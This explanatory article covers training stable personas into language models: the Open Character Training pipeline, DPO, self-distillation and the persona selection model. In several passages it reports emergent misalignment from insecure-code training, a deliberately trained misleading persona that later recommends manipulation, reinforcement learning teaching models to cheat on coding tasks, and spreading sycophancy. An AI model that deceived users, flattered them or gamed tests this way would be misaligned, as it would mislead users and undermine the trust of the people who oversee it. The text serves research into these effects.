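# Training Stable Personas into Language Models: Methods, Tests and Risks to Users

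## What a persona is and three ways to give a model one

The persona of a chat model is the recognisable character it shows in its replies: its manner, the values it appears to hold, and the way it describes itself. Developers choose much of this character. They can put written instructions before every conversation, alter the model's internal activity while it runs, or train the model further until the character becomes its default. The third method is called character training. People now rely on chat models for emotional support as well as for work, so it matters whether a trained persona lasts and how it affects users.

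Models with different personas can answer the same question in very different ways. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download from Meta, to have different characters, then asked each copy where to buy steroids. The original model answered "I can't help with that." The sarcastic copy said the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and added that plenty of legal supplements require no "shady dealers". The casual copy was "not really comfortable helping with that kind of thing" and recommended talking to "a healthcare pro". The poetic copy reflected on how rivers carve stone.

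None of them named a seller. Maiya and colleagues describe the change as one of manner over content. That is roughly right here, but the original model refuses and stops, while the sarcastic copy points the user towards supplements. The distinction is less clear for personas built around values. Maiya and colleagues also trained a malicious persona defined by the content of its advice, which its written description says should sound helpful but mislead.

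Researchers use the word "persona" loosely. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) note that nobody has yet defined it precisely for language models, so they use it to mean a behavioural disposition that one can describe in words and score against a rubric. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what could count as an individual mind in a language model, uses the word only for a stable profile that an observer could identify again. A model that a prompt has made rude has a rude persona under the first definition, but the second also requires it to be rude at other times and to other users. Much of the research on character training tests whether a disposition has become stable in this way.

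### From predicting text to answering questions

A chat model starts as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces. In pre-training, developers feed the network a large collection of books, news articles, code and forum conversations, and adjust the weights step by step so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in each document. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't yet been trained to respond to users.

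A model needs more than grammar to continue text well. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The base model behind one version of Claude, the chat model made by their employer Anthropic, continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. A network that can do this has to keep track of what David wants and knows. It therefore learns to write many characters as a by-product of pre-training.

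Developers can get a crude assistant from a base model without further training. They write a document that looks like a transcript between a user and an "Assistant", put the real question in the user's turn, and let the model write the next turn. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the Assistant's turns are helpful, accurate and harmless.

Post-training is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of a network on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example conversations and train the network to predict the replies in them, much as in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the kinds that score highly more likely. The scores can come from people, a program that checks the answer, or a judge model, which is a language model that rates or compares replies. Judge models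 are cheap but have biases, such as favouring whichever reply comes first. When Maiya and colleagues had a judge pick the more coherent of two replies, they kept only the verdicts that stayed the same after they swapped the order. They still warn that using models to grade models may introduce bias and circularity.

The example replies can also come from a model. In distillation, a teacher model writes them and a student model learns to reproduce them. The teacher may be a larger model, or the student itself with a prompt that makes it behave in the desired way.

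Training every weight in a large network takes a lot of memory, so researchers on modest budgets often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original network and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each weight matrix W it modifies, the adapter has two thin matrices, A and B, and the model computes with W + (α/r)·BA, where r is the shorter dimension of A and B and α is a fixed scaling number. Maiya and colleagues used r = 64 and α = 128. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, this means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or roughly 3%.

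### Prompting, steering and training

The easiest way to set a persona is a system prompt, hidden text placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. It changes only the text that the network continues, not the network itself. Anyone can write one in minutes, and deleting it removes the persona, but the model has to process it again in every conversation. Anything else in the conversation can also weaken its effect, including a user telling the model to stop pretending.

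Activation steering changes the network's internal activity. As the model produces each word or part of a word, its layers pass along a long list of numbers, called activations, and many traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of an online textbook on post-training, describes the usual way to find such a direction. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it, and the target model answers questions under both. The researcher averages the activations at a chosen layer over each set of answers, then subtracts the average for the suppressing prompts from the average for the others to get a persona vector v. Steering replaces the activation h at that layer with h + αv at every step, where α is the strength of the push (unrelated to the α in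 LoRA). A positive α strengthens the trait, a negative α weakens it, and an α of zero restores the original model.

Steering is as easy to undo as a prompt, and users cannot talk the model out of it. But it requires access to the network's internals, which customers of closed models do not have, and its strength is hard to tune. When Maiya and colleagues steered Llama towards sarcasm and asked whether vaccines are a way for doctors to make money, the reply switched to capital letters and then to a single chain of more than twenty hyphenated words. The copy they had trained to be sarcastic gave a rude but readable answer. Steering can also reduce general ability. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) first trained models on data that made them malicious, flattering or prone to making things up, then steered against those traits. This weakened the traits but also lowered scores on a common test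 of knowledge. Steering towards the bad trait during training, which reduced the pressure on the weights to shift in that direction, did much less damage.

Training changes the model's weights. It takes the most work and money of the three methods, since someone has to produce the data, pay for the computation and check what else has changed, but the persona then needs no prompt or intervention at run time. A developer who keeps a LoRA adapter as a separate file can undo the training by not loading the adapter. Once the changes are merged into the main weights, the developer has to return to a saved copy of the earlier model or train again.

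Which method works best depends on what one measures. Lambert, drawing on work by Maiya and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning gives a more robust persona than prompting and also outperforms steering. But *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that prompting did best on a personality questionnaire, and that in open-ended writing a prompt with a few examples expressed the requested trait more accurately than 2,048 steps of supervised fine-tuning (p = 0.0015). These results are compatible because *Psychological Steering in LLMs* measured how strongly a trait appears when someone asks for it, while Maiya and colleagues tested whether it persists when someone asks the model to drop it. Prompting may well produce the most vivid persona and also the one that is easiest to remove.

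### How the practice developed

Character training grew out of prompting. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic turned a base model into an assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations before each new conversation. They then trained the model's weights to reproduce that behaviour without the samples. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, introduced Constitutional AI. In this method, a model criticises and revises its own replies according to a short list of written principles, and a model, instead of people, compares replies for harmfulness.

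These methods aimed at helpful and harmless conduct in general. *Claude's Character*, a post Anthropic published in June 2024, says that with Claude 3 the company added a training stage aimed at "richer traits like curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness". Askell described the procedure in a podcast interview that Lambert quotes. Researchers write down traits, and the model writes questions relevant to them, answers the questions, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits. Askell emphasised that this needs no human data, though the post says it still needs people to check closely how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

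Anthropic has since published *Claude's Constitution*, a much longer description of the character it wants. According to Anthropic, the document plays a crucial role in training and is written primarily for Claude. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. Neither company has released its full training method, and outsiders had no complete example to study until November 2025, when Maiya and colleagues published their method with code, data and trained models. Lambert judged in mid-2026 that the basic trade-offs of character training were still unknown.

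### The persona selection model

A modest amount of fine-tuning can change a model's whole character rather than just teach it a few new phrases. Marks, Lindsey and Olah offer an explanation they call the persona selection model. In their account, pre-training gives a network a large repertoire of possible characters, and post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. They don't claim the idea is original, as several researchers had discussed it since 2022.

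Marks and colleagues state this in terms of probability. After pre-training, the network implicitly holds many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative and so on. Each training example pairs an input x with a reply y. Characters who would probably have given that reply gain weight, and the others lose it. For a character c, this is Bayes' rule:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

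As a hypothetical example, suppose the network gives a weight of 95% to a conscientious Assistant and 5% to a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, the conscientious one would insert a security hole 0.1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. Training on one example of code with such a hole multiplies their weights by 0.001 and 0.5, so the malicious one then has about 96% of the total weight. Real training takes much smaller steps, but under this theory they go in the same direction.

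The theory's main prediction is that training one trait will also shift other traits that tend to go with it in the people and characters of the pre-training text. Several odd results fit this prediction. Models trained to write insecure code without being asked have gone on to express a wish to harm humans, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of American states as 38. The theory also explains why having the user in the training example explicitly ask for insecure code prevents the broad misbehaviour. A conscientious character would supply the code on request too, so the example carries almost no information about character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares this to the difference between a child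 who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

This matters for persona design because a description that asks only for warmth may also bring in other traits common among warm characters, possibly including sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with people who are wrong. The theory is less good at predicting which additional traits will appear. Marks and colleagues list malicious, subversive and sarcastic characters as ones that insecure code would support, which leaves someone training a model on such code unsure which to expect.

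The theory implies that the characters exist before post-training begins, and this part can be tested directly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors in 17 saved stages of the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They could extract some after only 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from early stages still steered the finished chat model. This is good evidence that post-training inherits these directions, but weaker evidence that they were complete so early. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (1 would mean the same direction), and the vector for humour had barely emerged when pre-training ended.

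Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, put numbers on how far a trained trait spreads. They trained five models to give unsafe answers, or flattering ones, in one subject such as medicine, and had a judge model measure how often the same behaviour appeared in other subjects. After a probit transformation, which stretches rates between 0 and 100% onto an unlimited scale, the two rates lay close to a straight line:

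Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the slope b measures how readily the behaviour spreads. The fit was good for all 14 pairs of subjects in the main analysis (R² of at least 0.9). Predictions for a model left out of the fit were good for flattery (median R² of 0.94) and less good for unsafe advice (0.67). LoRA did not contain the spread, and in the largest model its slopes differed from those under full fine-tuning by at most 0.13. Training only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice but not of flattery, a difference the persona selection model gives no reason to expect. The experiment also tests something narrower than the theory's main prediction, because it measures how one trait spreads across subjects, not whether one trait brings in another.

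*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned a model on third-person stories about human characters. The stories contained no direct evidence about the Assistant, but the Assistant still took on habits of the characters it resembled. If friendly and helpful people in the stories talk about crows in certain situations, a friendly and helpful Assistant may start to do so too. This suggests that training selects among characters by their resemblance to the Assistant as well as by direct evidence about it.

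Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's side of a conversation in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model split about evenly. Post-training had also changed what the model wrote for the user, which is some evidence against the view that the network remains a neutral simulator with one well-chosen character inside it. But the result may only mean that the Assistant's traits leak into the other characters the model writes.

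The more serious doubt is Betley's argument in *RL creates split personas* (2026) that reinforcement learning rewards whatever works in a given setting, and so teaches a model to adopt a different persona in each. If a coding exercise rewards cheating, for example, training pushes the model towards cheating both in general and in exercises of that kind. Other training cancels the general tendency but leaves much of the specific one. The model would then behave admirably in conversation and cheat on difficult programming tasks. Betley reports no new experiments. The argument does not strictly contradict Marks and colleagues, who never claimed that the Assistant is one coherent character across all contexts. But it makes their theory much less useful in practice, because asking what the Assistant would do helps only if one knows which persona the model will adopt.

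*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true of present models but expects it to fail once reinforcement learning has pushed a model well beyond any character in its pre-training text. Marks and colleagues had noticed no weakening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they offer this as an impression, not a measurement. The doubt applies more to commercial assistants, whose developers keep adding reinforcement learning, than to the models of Maiya and colleagues, which have fewer than 10 billion weights and acquired their personas without any new reinforcement learning.

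## Training a persona from a written description, step by step

Maiya and colleagues trained eleven personas into each of three small open models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 3 4B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. All three were already chat models, so the training had to displace an existing assistant persona. Eight of the personas are mostly styles: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three concern values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, the loving one is gentle towards all living beings, and the misaligned one maliciously gives misleading advice.

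Maiya and colleagues trained every persona in the same way. They wrote a description of the character and trained a student model to imitate a stronger model playing it. They then had the student write about itself and trained it on what it wrote. One example is the nonchalant persona, a relaxed assistant that keeps its advice simple.

### The constitution

The description, called a constitution, is a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. One statement in the nonchalant constitution begins "I prefer to approach even serious or complex topics with a relaxed attitude". Another begins "I comfortably shrug off minor errors, misunderstandings, or inconveniences". Others cover casual wording, short answers and a liking for simple pleasures. Two of the statements affect more than the assistant's manner, because they have it suggest to people that their problems are smaller than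 they think. That advice is fine for someone worried about a typo but bad for someone with chest pain.

The statements are in the first person because a model will play the part. Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, contrasts them with the constitutions Anthropic wrote for comparing replies, whose entries begin "Choose the response that is". Lambert, a co-author of Maiya and colleagues' work, thinks imprinting a character is easier than producing data that match what the developer had in mind, because attempts to enforce a personality can easily go wrong in unexpected ways. The published constitutions are therefore versions that the team revised after testing early models.

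Later projects have used other kinds of description. *Persona Cartography*, a 2026 project, adapted the pipeline to the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Its researchers got better results from plain definitions of each trait than from highly tailored constitutions. *Building the zoo*, the unsigned notes of another 2026 project, describes a larger replication. That project asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write a character description of 120 to 200 words for each of 140 adjectives, and allowed it to refuse any word that did not name a disposition. It refused six, which left 134 traits to train.

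The description has to make sense to the student. *Persona Cartography* tested its pipeline on a model trained only on text from before 1930. The pipeline failed until the researchers rewrote the constitution, the prompts and the teacher's instructions in period English, changing "I am an AI assistant" to "I am a correspondent of the year 1928". The persona selection model would predict this failure, since a network that has never read about AI assistants has no such character to select. But modern phrasing in general also confused the pre-1930 model, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

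### Stage one: imitating a model in character

The teacher is GLM 4.5 Air, a larger open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Its system prompt introduces it as ChatGLM, "a new AI system" with a deep desire to express its character traits, and then gives the constitution word for word. The prompt also forbids it to mention the traits or add disclaimers. Maiya and colleagues found that giving the assistant a name and calling it new made the teacher take on the character more readily. GLM writes out its reasoning before it replies, so they also wrote the opening words of that reasoning. These expressed a wish to act in line with its traits and stopped where a list of those traits would come next.

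The student then answers the same user prompts without instructions, so it replies in its usual manner. Each prompt now has an in-character reply, which training treats as chosen, and an ordinary reply, which it treats as rejected. Maiya and colleagues left the system prompt and the teacher's reasoning out of the training data, so the student learns to be nonchalant without being asked.

Some of the prompts come from LIMA, a small public collection of varied requests. The others target the statements in the constitution. For each statement, Maiya and colleagues wrote five prompts by hand and had a larger Llama model produce 45 similar ones, for a total of about 500 per persona. One for the nonchalant persona reads "Oops, I sent an embarrassing typo to my boss. Now what?" In another, someone worried about existential risk from climate change wants to raise it with their parents. Maiya and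 colleagues found that such prompts, which give the character something to react to, greatly reduced the number of examples the student needed.

### How DPO uses the pairs

The student learns from these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). Reinforcement learning usually needs a separate model to score replies, and DPO does without one. It works on a fixed set of pairs, unlike the on-policy methods in which a student learns from replies it has only just written. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in May 2023, though according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*, it took others until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. For a single pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

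L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the user's prompt, y⁺ the chosen reply and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the student, at its current point in training, would write reply y to prompt x. π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a copy of the student frozen before training. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each log-ratio uses the natural logarithm and measures how much more or less likely a reply has become since training began. The difference between the two log-ratios, in square brackets, is the margin. The constant β, which Maiya and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how large the margin must be before the loss becomes small.

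At the start, the student and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose that after some training the chosen reply has a log-ratio of +6 and the rejected one −4. The margin is then 10, and multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives 1. Since σ(1) = 0.731, the loss is now −log 0.731 = 0.313.

A log-ratio of +6 means that the whole reply has become about 400 times as likely. Over a reply of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), this is an increase of only about 6% per token. The pair's effect on the weights is proportional to σ(−β · margin), so it weakens as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, this factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at a margin of 10, so the pair still has roughly half its original influence. With β = 1, the loss at the same margin would be below 0.0001 and the pair would hardly affect the student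 any more. A low β therefore lets training move the student further from its old habits.

A weakness of the formula is that it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the chosen reply's log-ratio falls to −10 and the rejected reply's to −20, the margin is still 10 and the loss still 0.313, but the nonchalant reply is about 22,000 times less likely than before training. The student can therefore lower the loss by learning to avoid its old answer, without learning to give the new one.

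Maiya and colleagues added two terms to deal with problems of this kind:

L = L_DPO + 0.1 · L_NLL + λ · L_KL

The first addition, L_NLL, is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen reply, −log π(y⁺|x), which supervised fine-tuning also minimises. It grows as the chosen reply becomes less likely. The second, L_KL, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that compares the student's next-token probabilities with the original model's at each token. It is zero only when the two agree, so it discourages changes that the pairs do not call for. *Building the zoo* set λ to 0.001, which makes this restraint light.

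The likelihood term seems to matter. In the same project's trial runs on four traits, plain DPO "collapsed to a trivial discriminator", which presumably means that the model could tell the two kinds of reply apart but had not learned to write the better kind. Adding the likelihood term with a weight of 0.1 fixed this.

Stage one alone changes the student a good deal. Maiya and colleagues asked Llama whether it is normal to call the police about a neighbour's barking dog. The original model gave a numbered list of six considerations, including noise ordinances and keeping a record of dates and times. After stage one, the model called the situation "a real headache" and suggested a cup of tea. It still gave most of the useful content, mentioning the ordinances, animal control, the landlord and a friendly chat with the neighbour, and it kept the police as a last resort.

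### What else the pairs teach

GLM wrote one reply in each pair and the student wrote the other, so besides nonchalance, the loss rewards the student for picking up anything else that distinguishes GLM's prose, such as phrases it uses often or the way it lays out an answer.

*Persona Cartography* removed this difference by having the teacher write the rejected reply as well. On Llama, adapters trained on these all-teacher pairs moved the intended trait more cleanly and disturbed the other traits less than adapters trained on the original kind of pair. Replacing GLM with another teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, made essentially no difference. This suggests that other capable models could replace GLM, which Lambert singles out as excellent at playing characters, at least when one teacher writes both replies and its quirks largely cancel out.

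A replication published as a blog post, *Open Character Training: Does model size matter?*, offers indirect evidence that much of what the original pairs contain is style. Its author repeated the pipeline for the sycophantic persona, then tried reinforcement learning in place of DPO. The author trained a reward model on pairs of the original kind, mixed with general helpfulness data, and rewarded the student for replies that scored well. The student's replies became shorter and kept opening with the same words. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell by 43%. Stronger restraint and a different starting point removed these patterns but also the sycophancy. The author concluded that the reward model had learned to recognise a writing style rather than a character. This was one person's experiment on one persona, but DPO learns from the same contrast between teacher and student,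 so it may well pick up some of the same style.

### Stage two: the student writes about itself

In the second stage, the partly trained student generates its own training data. Maiya and colleagues call this data introspective and divide it into two types, self-reflection and self-interaction.

For self-reflection, the student receives the same system prompt as the teacher, including the constitution. The student's own name replaces ChatGLM, and an extra line describes it as being in a reflective mood. It then answers ten requests 1,000 times each, and its answers differ because it picks each token partly at random. One request is to write a letter to an older version of itself, and another is to write a diary entry that future versions will use "to ground a sense of self". Others concern its backstory, primary drives, legacy and true purpose.

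One request is for a long Wikipedia-style biography. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name is short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and that it puts comfortable conversation ahead of efficiency. It listed "eight guiding principles", starting with an easy-going nature, and added that some see it as "a refreshing change from more buttoned-up AI assistants."

The model invented much of this, including the meaning of its name and the public that supposedly found it refreshing. The principles come from a constitution that was available to it as it wrote. "Introspective" therefore describes the genre of the text. The procedure neither requires the student to inspect its own workings nor checks whether what it writes about itself is true. This may not matter for training, because the aim is to make the description true by training on it.

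Self-interaction is a conversation between the student and a copy of itself. The program swaps the roles after each turn, so the copy about to speak is always the assistant and the other is always the user. Each persona has 2,000 ten-turn conversations. In half of them, the system prompt gives the copies complete freedom, and in the other half it invites them to reflect on themselves. For example, two sarcastic copies produced an extremely detailed account of watching paint dry. Maiya and colleagues chose ten turns after finding that shorter conversations were often unimaginative and longer ones tended to become too esoteric to follow.

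The student then trains on all 12,000 texts, about 8 million tokens, in a single pass of supervised fine-tuning. The system prompt is removed from the self-reflections, as in stage one. The conversations keep a shortened version that states that the other speaker is a copy but leaves out the constitution.

### Why a model might learn from its own writing

At first sight there should be nothing to learn. Fine-tuning on a text makes it more likely, but if a model trains on samples drawn from its own probabilities, under the same conditions in which it wrote them, the pushes cancel out on average. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, the average push over all possible replies y is

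Σ π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible replies always add up to 1.

The student learns because it writes with the constitution in its prompt but trains on that writing without it. Fine-tuning closes the gap between the two conditions. The blog replication describes the stage this way, as a form of prompt distillation. *Stage-two geometry*, another page of the 134-trait project's notes, reports that the loss for the trait "helpful" fell from about 1.38 to 0.86 during this stage, which gives an idea of the size of the gap. If this is the usual average per token, the student's typical probability for the next token rose from about 25% to 42%.

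The texts are about the student itself because Maiya and colleagues hoped they would teach details of the character beyond the constitution, as well as distilling the prompt. They drew on two earlier findings. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up traits from another model's output, even when the content seems irrelevant, such as strings of numbers, provided that both descend from the same pre-trained network. GLM and Llama do not, so this cannot happen in stage one, but in stage two the same model writes the texts and learns from them. The second finding concerns invented documents like the biography. Rowan Wang and colleagues changed what models appear to believe by training them on documents implying that AI assistants hold those beliefs.

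A ten-sentence constitution also leaves most of a character unspecified. A model asked for its backstory a thousand times has to make up the rest, while ordinary questions about typos and barking dogs would rarely prompt it to invent such details.

Maiya and colleagues present this explanation as speculation. They compared models with and without the second stage, and the models with both stages did better when they challenged the persona. But they did not vary the amount, diversity or source of the introspective text, or train on self-reflection and self-interaction separately. The models that went through both stages also had more training. Without a control given the same amount of extra training on ordinary in-character replies, it is hard to say how much the introspection itself contributes.

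*What the stage-two shared direction does*, from the 134-trait project, gives a partial answer. All 134 stage-two adapters moved the weights partly in the same direction, which accounted for about 15% of each adapter's squared size. When the project added this direction to a model, the share of replies in which the model spoke as a character rose from zero to 46%, and first-person words became more frequent. A control direction had no such effect. No individual trait can explain a direction that all the adapters share, so at least part of what stage two teaches is a general habit of speaking as somebody. The stage-one adapters also shared a similar component, but it was only about half as large.

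The example replies from Maiya and colleagues fit this. Asked for its favourite topic after stage one, the sarcastic Llama joked about cats and human drama. After stage two, it mocked the idea that code running on a server could have favourite topics. The researchers noticed that several personas commented on their own character in this way.

A stronger persona is not always better. After stage one, the misaligned persona was subtler and more believable, though it often slipped back into being a normal helpful assistant. After stage two, it stayed in character but recommended manipulation openly. The nonchalant Llama's final answer about the dog was shorter, no longer mentioned animal control or noise ordinances, and suggested enjoying the "free alarm system". It ended with "Life's too short to stress about barking dogs anyway. Just roll with it!" These are single replies that Maiya and colleagues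 picked as illustrations. Still, the final reply about the dog gives the user noticeably less practical information than the stage-one reply did, so more than the persona's manner seems to have changed.

### The risk of repetition

Training a model on model-written text can make its output less varied, an effect known as model collapse. Stage two carries this risk because one model writes all the training text, with 1,000 answers to each of only ten requests. Maiya and colleagues added to the risk by sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely. For example, if one word has a 90% probability and another has 10%, sampling at 0.7 raises the first to about 96%. They also excluded the least likely tokens. A student trained on this text learns the narrowed probabilities instead of the original ones.

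Their main remedy is self-interaction. They found the conversations far more varied in their prose than the self-reflections, and they report that including them made the collapse less severe and improved the trained model's writing. They give no measurements for this. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists the usual precautions as mixing in human data, using several different teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. It also cites evidence that developers can use synthetic data on a large scale without the catastrophic decline that the strongest accounts of collapse predict. A single round of self-training is unlikely to cause such a decline, and dull, repetitive replies are a more realistic worry.

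In the project behind *Building the zoo*, adapters for traits at the negative end of their scale repeated themselves 2.21 times as much as the others. The stage-two training texts for those traits were only 1.20 times as repetitive, so most of the difference must have come from something other than repetitive training text. Removing duplicates from the data would therefore probably not eliminate it.

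### Settings and merging

Both stages train LoRA adapters of rank 64 on batches of 32 examples, so one pass through the 12,000 introspective texts takes 375 steps. Stage one can be shorter. The 134-trait project used 445 pairs for each trait, which took 13 steps.

Rank 64 may be more than a persona needs. *Persona Cartography* reduced the rank to 1, the smallest possible, and still produced a strong change in the trait being trained. Rank 1 has one sixty-fourth as many numbers to train. But the paper trained single Big Five traits, and a character with ten separate statements in its constitution might need a higher rank.

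The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is less certain. The paper by Maiya and colleagues gives it as 5⁻⁵, which is literally 1/3,125, or 0.00032. They almost certainly meant 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.00005, since the paper writes the rate for a separate classifier in the same odd way. Common practice also supports the lower value. The tutorial *How to align open LLMs in 2025 with DPO* recommends a much lower rate for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning and uses 5 × 10⁻⁶. The likely value is ten times that, and the literal one is 64 times. For anyone repeating the work, the released training scripts are a safer source for the value than the paper.

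The final step combines the two adapters into one. According to the 134-trait project's notes, the stage-one adapter gets a weight of 1.0 and the stage-two adapter 0.25. Write B₁A₁ for the change to a weight matrix from stage one and B₂A₂ for the change from stage two, leaving out the constant scaling factor. The intended result is then B₁A₁ + ¼B₂A₂. But the software library that the project used combines the thin matrices before multiplying them:

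(B₁ + ½B₂)(A₁ + ½A₂) = B₁A₁ + ¼B₂A₂ + ½B₁A₂ + ½B₂A₁

The last two terms pair one stage's matrix with the other's, and across the 134 traits they were about 80% as large as the entire merged change. The project later published a second set of adapters that were merged exactly. Its notes describe the original run as "bug-faithful" to the method of Maiya and colleagues, which implies that their released models have the same flaw. If so, those models contain a large component that neither stage trained. Tests would still measure how the models behave, but it would be harder to tell which stage produced the behavior.

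## Using the model itself as the teacher

In the pipeline of Maiya and colleagues, another model wrote the in-character replies before training began, and the student learned from that fixed set. On-policy self-distillation doesn't need another model. The student writes a reply to an ordinary prompt. A copy of the same model, with the full character description in its prompt, then computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in the reply. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. If this works, the student learns to behave as though the description were in its prompt.

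The teacher is a copy of the model whose only advantage is a longer prompt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of the method, describes such a teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed".

The second stage of the earlier pipeline also used the student as its own teacher, but there the model wrote its training texts with the constitution in its context. Here the student writes without the constitution, and the prompted copy only scores the text. The student therefore trains on the situations that its own replies lead to, including the awkward ones.

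### How errors build up over a conversation

A student that imitates another model's text learns only from the kinds of conversation that model would have. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that if the student makes an early mistake the teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation its training did not cover, then drifts further from what it was trained on. For a sarcastic assistant, the mistake might be one bland answer. That answer becomes part of the text the model has to continue, which makes a bland assistant a more plausible character for the rest of the conversation.

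Suppose a model has a 1% chance of slipping out of character at each turn and never recovers. On average, it spends about half a turn out of character in a 10-turn conversation and 15 turns in a 60-turn one, a 28-fold increase for a conversation six times as long. If it recovered straight after each slip, it would average only 0.6 turns out of character in 60.

On-policy training gives the student practice at recovering from its own slips, because they appear in the training conversations. The teacher's probabilities after a slip show how the character would continue.

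### Two ways to measure the gap

On-policy training usually measures the gap between student and teacher by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. Write T(i) for the probability the teacher gives to token i and S(i) for the student's:

Forward: D(T‖S) = Σ T(i) · log( T(i) / S(i) )

Reverse: D(S‖T) = Σ S(i) · log( S(i) / T(i) )

Forward and reverse KL divergence compare the same pairs of probabilities. *B-OPSD* (2026) notes that the forward direction weights each log-ratio by the teacher's probabilities and the reverse direction by the student's.

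Suppose there are three possible next words. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms,

D(T‖S) = 0.5290 − 0.1057 − 0.0461 = 0.377

D(S‖T) = −0.2939 + 0.3965 + 0.4605 = 0.563

In the forward direction, nearly all the loss comes from the first word, to which the teacher assigns a high probability and the student a lower one. In the reverse direction, the largest loss comes from the third word, which the student would produce 20% of the time and the teacher hardly ever.

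The two directions can also rank students differently. Suppose a teacher gives two good words a probability of 0.49 each and a bad word 0.02. One student almost always picks the first good word (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), while another spreads its choices almost evenly (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). The forward divergence is lower for the second student (0.32 against 1.24) because it covers both good words, even though it picks the bad one a third of the time. The reverse divergence is lower for the first (0.58 against 0.67) because it rarely picks the bad word, even though it nearly ignores the second good one.

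For a persona, reverse KL should suppress out-of-character remarks and reproduce catchphrases exactly, but it may make the character monotonous. Forward KL should preserve variety, but it allows more out-of-character remarks.

### Playing characters from books

*OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) applied self-distillation to role-play. The teacher receives a character profile of about 2,000 tokens covering background, psychology, relationships, manner of speech and sample dialogue, while the student receives a summary of about 100 tokens. For Sherlock Holmes, the summary includes his deductive skill, his arrogance, Baker Street and Watson. The profile adds his monograph on tobacco ash, his violin, and his habit of describing feelings in clinical terms.

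Before training anything, the researchers measured how much the longer description improved consistency. Qwen2.5-7B played 50 characters with each description, and a judge model scored its consistency out of 100. It averaged 76.2 with the full profile and 58.1 with the summary, a gap the student has to close. The gap was only 5.2 points for the character's identity but 28.5 for the character's knowledge, which a model can't work out from a name and two or three adjectives.

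The training has three special features. The first concerns the teacher's weights, which follow the student's slowly. After each step, the program updates them as

new teacher = 0.995 · old teacher + 0.005 · current student

At this rate, the teacher takes about 138 steps to absorb half of a change in the student. The teacher can therefore benefit from what the student learns without the student's target changing sharply at every step. When Xu and colleagues used the student's current weights as the teacher instead, the score on their main benchmark fell from 3.51 to 3.26 out of 5.

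Another feature is a switch between the two KL directions. At each token, the program computes the entropy H of the teacher's probabilities, which is higher when more words would do. It then sets

g = σ( (H − μ) / τ )

loss = (1 − g) · D(S‖T) + g · D(T‖S)

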